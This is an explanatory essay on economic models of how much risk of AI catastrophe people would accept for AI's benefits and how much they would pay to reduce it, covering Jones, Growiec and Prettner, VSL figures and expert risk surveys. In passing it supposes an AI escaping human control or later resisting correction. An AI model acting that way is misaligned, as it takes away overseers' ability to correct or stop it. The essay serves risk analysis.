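# How much risk of AI catastrophe ordinary people would accept for the benefits of transformative AI

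## The question and the quantities it depends on

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and medicine at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It might make people much richer and let them live much longer. It might also kill all or nearly all of them, which is what "catastrophe" means here. The Stanford economist Charles Jones and, more recently, the philosopher Nick Bostrom have calculated how large a risk of catastrophe the benefits would justify. The answer depends on whose values the calculation uses. A typical citizen cares mostly about their own life, their family and the next few decades, and may reach a very different figure from a longtermist, who holds that effects on the very long-run future matter most.

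In its simplest form the choice is a gamble. With probability p everyone dies, and with probability 1 − p everyone alive gets great wealth and a long life. Refusing the gamble leaves life as it is. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, puts such choices in the standard form of expected utility: weight the value of each outcome by its probability, add, and pick the action with the highest total. Let death count as zero, let V₀ be the value of the life a person expects without transformative AI, and let V₁ be the value of their life if it arrives and goes well. Going ahead is then better as long as (1 − p) × V₁ exceeds V₀, and the highest tolerable p is

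p* = 1 − V₀/V₁.

This p* is the person's acceptable risk, the highest one-off probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is at least as good as never going ahead. It is 50% if success would double the value of their life, and 9% if success would improve it by a tenth.

The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on the size of the benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, based on a survey from June and July 2026, the median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI advances rapidly and 85 if it advances slowly, compared with 79 today. With rapid progress, advanced economies would grow 5% a year in 2050, more than double the recent rate, but people's satisfaction with their lives would hardly change. A 40-year-old American can expect to live about 41 more years. Gaining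 another ten would justify a risk of about 20%, if those years are valued the same as the rest and greater wealth is ignored. The theoretical models mostly assume much larger benefits than ten extra years.

### Going ahead at all, and going ahead now

Acceptable risk is based on a comparison between going ahead with transformative AI and never going ahead. A pause, meaning a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing or deploying the most capable AI systems, usually involves a different choice, between going ahead now and going ahead later, when the danger may be smaller. That choice depends on how many percentage points one year's delay must reduce the probability of catastrophe by to be worthwhile.

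Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10% today, and waiting a year reduces the value of going ahead by 1% of V₁, because the benefits come later and the person may die before they arrive. Going ahead now is worth 0.90 × V₁. Going ahead next year is worth 0.99 × V₁ times the chance that all goes well, so the risk has to fall by about 0.9 of a percentage point, to about 9.1%, to make up for the wait. A high acceptable risk is therefore not by itself a reason to hurry. The same person might accept a 50% risk if the only alternative were never having transformative AI, and still prefer to wait a year if waiting would lower the risk from 10% to 9%.

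### What people pay to avoid small risks

Economists have long compared the risk of death with money using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people pay for a small reduction in their risk of death divided by the size of that reduction. If 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and each pays $1,000 to remove it, together they spend $10 million and prevent one death on average. Their VSL is therefore $10 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency cautions in *Mortality Risk Valuation* that this figure is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

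Most of the evidence comes from wages. If two jobs are alike except that one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers each year and pays $1,000 more, the workers who take it are accepting risk at a rate of $10 million per death. Economists can make the same inference from purchases of smoke detectors and car safety equipment. Values inferred from such choices are called revealed preferences, while those inferred from surveys that ask people what they would pay are called stated preferences. For a 1997 report to Congress, the EPA drew on 26 studies, 21 of them about wages and five about stated preferences. Both methods are imperfect, because workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are and survey respondents do not hand over any money.

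US agencies now mostly use figures above $10 million for the value of a statistical life. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the Department of Health and Human Services' central estimate as $14.1 million, with low and high estimates of $6.6 million and $21.5 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists a current figure of $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or around $11.7 million after inflation, according to The Independent's *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life* (2026).

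Agencies also choose when to apply the VSL. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules on fine particles and ozone (GBH, *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*, 2026). The agency said its past valuations were too uncertain (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026). A month later the Consumer Product Safety Commission announced that it was withdrawing 2024 guidance that had doubled the VSL for children (Federal Register, 2026).

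### Why the figure does not scale up

Multiplying a risk of death by the value of a statistical life (VSL) is less reliable when the risk is large. As a first illustration in an article by Gilson (2026), Jones multiplies a 1% risk by a VSL of $10 million, which makes avoiding that risk worth $100,000. That is more than a year's output per person in the United States, about $86,000. By the same method, avoiding a 10% risk would be worth $1 million, and avoiding certain death would be worth $10 million, which hardly anyone has. The EPA's practice grew out of regulations that cut risks by at most about 1 in 1,000 a year, a hundredth of a 10% risk.

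The mathematics shows where the multiplication fails. Lashkari writes VSL as u/u′, the value of being alive at one's present wealth divided by the value of one more dollar. That ratio is an exchange rate for the next sliver of risk, and it moves as soon as large sums change hands. Consider a person with $2 million of lifetime wealth, counting future earnings, for whom each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of well-being, and whose VSL is $10 million. Expected utility then gives these amounts:

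| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would take to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $98,000 | $104,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $790,000 | $1.5 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $1.8 million | $295 million |

For tiny risks the three sums are about equal, so regulators can use one number. For large risks they differ. Someone paying to avoid a risk can't pay more than they own, while someone paid to accept one can enjoy the money only if they survive, and benefits less from each additional million. People who accept a risk of catastrophe in exchange for the benefits of AI are in the second position, so multiplying VSL by the risk understates what those benefits would have to be worth.

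How fast the right-hand column grows depends on risk aversion (γ), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person has more. The table uses a γ of 1, which means that when wealth doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much. If γ were 2, an extra dollar would be worth a quarter as much, well-being from money would have a ceiling, and no amount of money could persuade this person to accept a risk above about 17%. Lashkari derives a γ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8 from studies of how VSL rises with income, which is low enough for great wealth to keep much of its appeal. But that estimate relies on comparisons between ordinary incomes, and transformative AI might move people's incomes far outside that range.

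### Years of life, impatience and other people

The other main benefit is longer life, and γ can also measure how quickly extra years, rather than extra consumption, lose value as a person has more of them. Someone with a high γ over years would not risk forty fairly safe years for a chance at four hundred.

Pure time preference (ρ) is the yearly rate at which people value later benefits less simply because they come later. It has a large effect on the value of a benefit that lies mostly in the far future. Kearsley calculates that the 40.7 years an average 40-year-old has left count as 23.1 years at a discount rate of 3% and 13.7 years at 7%. Those rates are regulatory conventions, not measurements of anyone's impatience, but they show the effect of discounting. If this person were offered a thousand years of life, all equally good, the formula for p* would give an acceptable risk of 96%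 with no discounting. At 3%, the thousand years count as only about 34, and the acceptable risk falls to about a third. At 7%, they count as about 15, and it falls to about a tenth.

The analysis so far treats catastrophe as one's own death. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist now, or will exist anyway, count. Everyone dying is then as bad as some eight billion individual deaths, and the loss of future generations adds nothing. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals, and many people would answer that it is worse. The continuation value (F) is the extra value a person places on humanity continuing after them, in units of the value of their own remaining life. If success would double the value of that life, the acceptable risk is 50% when F is 0, about 33% when F is 1, and about 8% when F is 10.

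### Accepting a risk and having it imposed

A p* from this kind of calculation is the risk a person could rationally accept, given their values and the stakes. It may differ from the risk they say they accept in a poll, since they may doubt the benefits or may never have thought about the question before. Neither figure determines what risk others may impose on them. A patient may agree to an operation with a 5% chance of death and still object, with good reason, to a stranger who exposes them to the same danger without asking. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports a departing employee's charge that AI companies are "gambling with our lives", and that complaint would stand even if many people would accept the odds.

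Standard cost-benefit analysis does little to address it. As the EPA explains, a policy passes the test if the winners could in principle compensate the losers, regardless of how the gains and losses are distributed. After a catastrophe, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

### How likely experts think catastrophe is

To judge whether a risk is acceptable, we need an estimate of how large it is. The most useful current figures come from a standing panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their estimates of the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses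 the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 5% and 10%. The rapid scenario is closer to transformative AI. The median estimate for extinction in that scenario should be lower than 10%, perhaps much lower, because the 10% also includes catastrophes that some people survive.

Other recent estimates look more alarming partly because they use a lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, over three rounds in late 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that for 18 of the 24, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough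 to count as catastrophic. It adds that many risk frameworks call a 10% chance over five years intolerable. That is a standard for how much risk may be imposed on the public.

Individual researchers do estimate the chance of extinction itself. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such numbers and that stating them as percentages makes them seem more authoritative than they are. Estimates also vary widely, which supports her objection. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites one prominent researcher at 99% and another at effectively zero. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks,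 but 43% thought such risks were overstated. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety arguments. The survey's response rate was 10%, so the sample may not be typical.

Older surveys are now mainly of historical interest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The researchers' median estimate of the probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%, or 10% on one wording. That category is wider than catastrophe, since people could permanently lose control and still survive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports an earlier exercise with 22 forecasters who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and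 the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

The 2023 survey drew heavy criticism. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part and told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that few respondents were likely to have analyzed the risks carefully. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same 5% median, so worried enthusiasts cannot have produced it. She grants that the forecasts are rough, but argues that any decision to rush or regulate a technology already relies on somebody's guess. When the guesses differ this much, the average may be the wrong figure to use. Lashkari raises the possibility that people who dislike unknown odds would plan for the worst probability they find credible, and would then go ahead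 only if their acceptable risk exceeded that much higher figure.

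## Charles Jones's model of growth against extinction risk

Jones asks how long society should keep using AI at a given risk of catastrophe, and does not estimate that risk. The model first appeared in a 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, and was published in American Economic Review: Insights as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*. According to SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow, the model began as a back-of-the-envelope exercise and the results surprised him. He wanted to find out which assumptions matter most, so his figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

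### When to stop

In the first model, society runs AI for T years and then switches it off for good. While AI runs, the average person's consumption (the goods and services they use in a year) grows at a rate g, and each year brings a probability δ that everyone dies. Jones simplifies by making all the growth and all the risk arrive at the start. Survivors then consume c = c₀e^(gT) every year, where c₀ is consumption today, and the probability of surviving is e^(−δT). Let u(c) be the well-being a person gets from a year at consumption c, with death again counting as zero. Society picks the T that makes

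e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

as large as possible. The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the choice.

Consider one more year of AI. It costs each person δ × u(c), the added chance of death times the well-being they would lose. It also raises their consumption by g × c, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the well-being from one more dollar. Society should stop when the cost equals the gain, and rearranging gives

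u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones calculates its current value from a VSL of $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That makes each year worth $250,000, about six times the $40,000 an average American consumes a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. So the rule is to run AI until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption.

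In the main example, the growth rate g is 10%, five times the United States average over the past 150 years. The extinction risk δ is 1%, though Jones calls his values for the risk "completely made up". With these values, AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six. How much richer people must become first depends on γ, which here means risk aversion over consumption.

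If γ is 1 (log utility), the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c/c₀). For that value to reach 10, the logarithm has to rise by 4, which means a 55-fold increase in consumption. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the probability of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If γ is 2, the value of a year is 7 × (c/c₀) − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today.

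| γ | Years AI runs | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Highest risk accepted for instant unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | anything below 100% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 8% |

The middle three columns agree with the paper's table. If δ is 2%, however, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so nobody should start using the AI, whatever their γ. For a person with log utility, the optimal number of years to use the AI falls from 40 to zero as the yearly risk rises from 1% to 1.67%, a much narrower range than that of expert estimates of the risk.

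The 33% is the risk this person runs by stopping at the best moment. The same 55-fold rise in consumption would lift their well-being from 6 to 10, so by the formula for p* they would accept any risk up to 40% to get it. But the gamble is much less attractive than the 55-fold rise suggests, because a two-in-three chance of a 10 is worth 6.7, only 12% more than the 6 they already have. With γ at 2, stopping at the best moment raises expected well-being by 1.4%. In either case, someone who planned for a yearly risk of 1% but faced 1.3% would gain nothing.

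### Why unlimited wealth is worth so little

When γ is 2, well-being is 7 − c₀/c. It is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, 6.75 if it doubles again, and 6.98 after a 55-fold rise, but it never reaches 7. Even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight could therefore raise well-being by only a sixth, and the acceptable risk would be 1 − 6/7, or one in seven. The last column of the table gives the same limit for the other values of γ. With log utility, well-being has no ceiling, and infinite wealth would be worth any gamble that left some chance of survival. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of economics uses a γ above 1.

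The model's results depend heavily on whether he is right about γ. Lashkari's range of 0.3 to 0.8 falls where the model accepts high extinction risk, while *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) puts measured values at around 1.5. In either case, the model extrapolates from a curve fitted to ordinary incomes to 55 times present consumption and beyond.

The ceiling may also rise. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a summary and extension of the model for the effective altruism movement, includes an argument for this from the economist Philip Trammell. He argues that someone with infinite wealth today can live better than someone with infinite wealth could a thousand years ago, because they can buy medicines and machines that did not exist then. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 10, the person with a γ of 2 would accept a 40% risk for unlimited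 consumption instead of 14%. We can't use data on wages and smoke detectors to estimate how high the ceiling could go.

### Adding longer lives

In Jones's richer model, the choice is whether to adopt AI permanently or never, rather than how long to run it. Adoption carries a one-off probability of killing everyone immediately, and Jones calculates the highest acceptable probability. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and each person has a 1% chance of dying each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes unlimited, and the yearly chance of dying either stays the same or halves.

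| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Unlimited consumption, same mortality | Unlimited consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The 7.1% risk people would accept for unlimited consumption is half the one in seven from the simple model, because people in this model get 2% growth even if they refuse AI and would eventually approach the ceiling without it.

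Halving mortality has a far greater effect, multiplying the acceptable risk at least fourfold for anyone with a γ of 2 or 3. Jones explains that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". The ceiling on yearly well-being limits the value of more consumption, but each extra year of life is as good as the last apart from discounting. With Jones's net discount rate of 1%, which works in the formula like one person's impatience, and a 1% yearly chance of dying, the rest of a life is worth 1/0.02, or 50, undiscounted years. Halving the chance of dying raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. The acceptable risk for the longer life alone is therefore 1 − 50/67, or 25%. Wealth adds the remaining few percentage points in the table's figures.

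The acceptable risk also depends heavily on impatience, which the discount rate measures. Halving mortality would justify a 50% risk at a discount rate of zero, but only 12.5% at a rate of 3%. Age matters too, and the model handles it crudely. If the chance of dying is 1% a year at every age, a person of any age can expect to live another hundred years, whereas a 40-year-old American can actually expect about 41. If AI doubled those 41 years, the acceptable risk at a 1% discount rate would be higher, at about 35%, because less of the benefit lies in the remote future. Bostrom's model, in which longer life is the main benefit, treats age and impatience more fully.

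Jones also tries a net discount rate of −0.45%, with unlimited consumption. The model counts people not yet born, so the rate is pure time preference minus the birth rate and can be negative. With a γ of 2 and no change in mortality, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. With mortality halved, it rises from 30% to 91%, because lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and at this discount rate that makes the future eleven times more valuable. Citizens who care only about their own lives and the lives of people around them have no reason to accept a 91% risk, since that figure depends on counting every additional person born in later centuries.

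### Rich and poor, winners and losers

Both models describe an average American and assume that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. Jones observes that people in the poorest countries, and poor people in the United States, should be more willing than the rich to risk their lives for higher living standards. Under his formulas, with δ at 1%, γ at 2 and the same curve of well-being for everyone, a person who consumes half the average would want AI to run for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11%. A person who consumes twice the average, or $80,000 a year, already values a year of life at 13 years of their own consumption, or about $1 million. This is above the limit of 10, so they would not want to run AI at all.

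Unequal gains from AI would also divide people, because how long each person would want to run it depends on the growth of their own consumption, not the economy's. With a yearly risk of 1% and a year of life worth six years' consumption, anyone whose consumption would grow by less than 6% a year would be better off if AI were never run. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, most people could be in that position even in an economy growing by 10% a year.

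The average citizen doesn't make the decision either. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026) that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make it, and that these people's careers suggest an unusually low fear of existential risk. Competition may also push them to go ahead when they would prefer to wait. Humanity could then act as if its γ were 1 or less, even though most people have a higher γ.

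### Risk that changes, and the case for waiting

The main example assumes a constant yearly risk of 1%. If the danger lies mainly in the moment when AI first escapes human control, stopping some years later saves nobody, and the all-or-nothing model fits better. People may also learn about the risk over time. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, and nobody knows which. The average is still 1%, but every year without disaster makes zero risk more likely. A person with log utility would then never switch AI off, and their total risk would approach 50%. For a person with a γ of 2, the optimal period of AI use would lengthen only from 4.5 years to 5, because they gain so little from further growth that evidence of safety hardly affects their choice.

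Houlden drops the assumption that growth stops when AI does. In the simple model, with γ close to 1, 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the optimal time to run AI is 37 years. If the economy can grow at 2% without AI, and the risk builds up over time instead of arriving at the start, the optimal time falls to 15 years. In some other cases it falls to zero.

Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out safety research, and that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered. He considers spending on safety in a later paper. Houlden adds a six-month pause to the model, assuming that AI brings 30% growth and that the pause cuts the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. At best, it raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%. In the other cases, it lowers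 that value by up to about 0.4%, because people wait longer for the growth.

Houlden then lets society choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling steadily for as long as it lasts. The best pause is five years in one case, which cuts the yearly risk to 0.6%, and 13 years in another, which cuts it to 0.27%. In the original results, not pausing was best for most people with a higher γ. In August 2025, however, Houlden reported that the code had settled on local optima instead of the best answers, and that corrected code finds worthwhile pauses where the published table shows none, so the table is poor evidence against pausing. The model also assumes that risk falls simply because time passes, and Houlden warns that a pause without investment in safety would probably achieve little.

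### Extra people and the end of humanity

If AI can double the human lifespan, harsimony argues, it can surely change the birth rate too. The post therefore assumes that AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, and calculates the acceptable risk for a total utilitarian, who adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives. That risk rises from 30% in Jones's version to 52%. With fast enough population growth, it would exceed 100%, which is impossible for a probability.

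To avoid this, harsimony assumes that each additional person adds less value than the last, just as γ makes additional consumption less valuable. If value rises with the logarithm of population, the acceptable risk is 36%. A more sharply curved function gives 8%, and at the present population size that figure hardly depends on how fast the population grows. Choosing among these functions means deciding how much it matters to create new people. On a person-affecting view, creating them doesn't matter at all, so the increase from 30% to 52% disappears.

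The post also covers what happens when society faces several such decisions in a row. A civilisation that accepted a 30% risk three times would have a 34% chance of surviving. A cutoff that is reasonable for a single, final choice can be ruinous when applied repeatedly, and AI companies release new models several times a year.

Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad as the certain death of a random 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people feel that the first is worse, and Jones grants that this would lower the acceptable risk. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary explanation for this feeling. Having children who outlive them can partly or fully protect people against their own mortality, but not against extinction.

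This weakens the claim that longer life and extinction risk are measured in the same units. The person with a γ of 2 in the earlier example would accept a 30% risk for unlimited consumption and half the mortality. If they also valued the continuation of humanity as much as the rest of their own life (an F of 1), they would accept about 18%. If they valued it ten times as much, they would accept about 4%.

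### A much lower threshold

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner reach far more cautious conclusions with the same kind of utility function. They argue that explosive growth would require AI to take over management and politics, because slow human decisions would otherwise limit growth. The largest benefits would then come at the same time as the greatest danger. The danger can also come late, if an AI that starts with good goals later resists correction. They use "doom" to mean either extinction or permanent human disempowerment, but their calculations treat it as extinction.

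Their baseline has a γ of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year after AI takes over. Under these assumptions, a planner acting for everyone would accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it were below 0.28%. The planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away. An earlier version of the paper used a γ of 2 and put the acceptable immediate risk at about one in 100,000. Log utility, with the same discounting and growth, gives about 45%.

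In one scenario, the yearly risk rises with the logarithm of consumption, so growth itself makes the world more dangerous. The economists' numerical search found no risk low enough for the planner to develop the technology. But anyone who discounts the future at 3% must find some small enough risk worth taking, and the economists' formulas imply one that starts at roughly 1 in 20,000 a year and climbs slowly. Even with log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% immediate risk, though at 30% growth people would make up that loss in about seven years.

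Most of the gap between 0.28% and Jones's figures comes from one choice of units. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and give life at that minimum a value of zero. Their thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum, which would mean a person could survive on about a dollar a year. On that scale, people are already so close to the upper limit of well-being that growth adds almost nothing. Someone with a γ of 1.5 would value a year of life at about 430 years of consumption, and would not take a dangerous job at the wages employers actually pay. Replacing the 430 with Jones's six, and keeping everything else in the baseline, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

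## What people would pay to lower the risk

In Jones's 2024 model, people can use AI or stop using it, but they can't make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) instead assumes that companies will develop AI whatever happens, and asks how much people should pay to reduce the chance that it kills them.

### Covid and the value of a life

His first benchmark is the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed at home and businesses closed. If Americans gave up that much because of a 0.3% risk, a larger risk from AI might justify giving up at least as much.

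Jones doesn't rely heavily on the comparison. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. He and two colleagues had earlier calculated that Americans should have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44%. Lashkari points out that Covid clearly caused individual deaths and that the cost of fighting it was well defined, while both the threat and the remedy are vaguer for AI. The economist Judith Chevalier notes in *Existential AI risk* (2025) that people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, whereas nobody can buy private protection against extinction.

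The second benchmark is the value of a statistical life. At $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That payment protects the rest of a person's life, so they can spread it over the years before the danger arrives. Over two decades, it comes to about 5% of GDP a year. But this figure assumes the payment removes the entire risk, and safety spending might remove only a little of it.

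### The condition for optimal spending

Jones's model adds this missing piece. A person with income y spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. If the person survives, the rest of their life is worth V, discounted to today. They choose the x that makes

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × V

as large as possible. At the best x, the well-being lost by giving up one more dollar equals the extra chance of survival it buys, times V. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this condition becomes

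s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V/(u′(c) × c).

The first term on the right, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the risk itself. The third is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption, about 180 for a VSL of $10 million and consumption of $56,000 a year. For a low-end estimate, Jones uses an η of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, which gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

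The full model must assume how much large sums lower the risk. In the baseline, a 1% risk arrives after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. With a γ of 2 over consumption, Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. His other cases change one assumption at a time.

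| Case | Share of GDP spent each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
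| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The last case sets the continuation value (F) at 2, which triples what is at stake. The other cases all give future generations no weight.

Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2%, the VSL from between $5 million and $15 million, and the effectiveness of spending from nearly its full possible range. Average optimal spending was 8.1% of GDP. Optimal spending was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. The average rose to 18.4% with an F of 2 and to 20.7% when the risk could be as high as 10%.

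### An error in the units

These percentages are much too high for the assumptions behind them. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At a VSL of $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. The first dollars spent reduce the risk slightly more than later ones, but each still buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

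The mismatch arises because the model's period lasts ten years. People pay for safety in every one of those years, but the model counts only one year of lost consumption and compares it with a value of life measured in multiples of one year's consumption. With the same units on both sides, optimal spending in the baseline is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and spending 15.8% of GDP is optimal at a risk of 10% rather than 1%. Most of the simulations with risks of up to 2% would also give zero. The low-end estimate of 1.8% becomes the total for the whole decade, or about 0.2% of GDP a year.

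The case for large spending doesn't depend on this model, though, because its assumption about effectiveness is a guess and a fairly pessimistic one. A more useful calculation is how much the risk would have to fall to justify a given sum. In slides dated August 2025, Jones calls spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of US GDP, easy to justify. If a life is valued at $10 million, that sum is worth spending if it prevents 10,000 expected American deaths, which means lowering each American's risk by 0.003 of a percentage point. If the risk is 1%, that is 1/340 of it. Spending 1% of GDP every year for a decade, about $3.1 trillion, would have to remove roughly a tenth of the same risk. Nobody has measured whether safety research can do either, but the first requirement looks modest.

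Actual spending is far lower. The software engineer Stephen McAleese estimated that global spending on existential risk from AI was a little over $100 million in 2024, according to DT Next's *Future-proofing*. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave roughly $0.6 billion in 2025 and expect to give about $1.9 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Those sums leave out the AI companies' own work and most government money. The Alignment Project, a government-led programme described by UK AISI, totals £27 million. At US values of life, $1.9 billion would be worth spending if it lowered each American's risk by about one in 1.8 million. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and that still holds after the correction unless safety spending is nearly useless or the risk is extremely small.

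Growiec and Prettner reach a higher figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that a planner would permanently give up at least 10% of consumption to eliminate even a 1% risk. At their growth rate of 30% a year, a 10% cut leaves consumption only about four months behind where it would otherwise be.

### Accepting a risk and paying to shrink it

The same person can accept a high risk from AI and want to spend heavily on reducing it. In one set of slides, Jones presents both the large risks that people in his 2024 model would accept and the case for spending far more on safety.

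The acceptable risk depends on how V₁, the value of life if AI goes well, compares with V₀, its value without AI. Once people go ahead with AI, each percentage point of risk they remove is worth 1% of V₁, whatever V₀ is. Suppose that success would double the value of someone's life, so their acceptable risk is 50%, and that the actual risk is 10%. They should go ahead, but removing a percentage point of risk is worth 2% of V₀ to them, twice what it would be worth if the same risk threatened their life without AI. Greater benefits therefore raise both the acceptable risk and the value of safety work.

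This reasoning works best for safety measures that cost only money. If a measure also delays AI, people have to consider the benefits they would lose, which will matter a lot to someone who expects a great deal from AI. Lashkari doubts that society can decide how much to reduce the risk separately from how fast to develop AI, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect the speed of development. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, thinks that sharply slowing AI is the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence. He doesn't expect that to happen, because AI is too valuable economically.

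Safety research may reduce the risk without delaying more capable AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that initially gives 50% of its computing power to making its AI more capable, 45% to serving customers and 5% to safety research. If customers give up some of their share for extra safety research, most of it early on, the more capable AI arrives on the same dates as before. The customers lose the equivalent of about two months' service. The probability of catastrophe (permanent loss of human control, whether or not anyone dies) falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. These probabilities illustrate the mechanism in a hypothetical scenario and aren't estimates of its real effect.

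Customers may lose less if some of the computing power for safety comes from research instead of from them. Gan finds that this is the case when research takes up more than about 64% of a company's computing power, even though cutting research delays more capable models. One leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. For a company like that, slowing down somewhat may be part of the least costly way to improve safety.

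Companies also have a reason to spend too little on safety, even if their own staff are worried. Jones describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each company believes that its rivals will race ahead whatever it does and that it may be the safest of them, so it decides to race too. He suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

### What asteroid defence suggests

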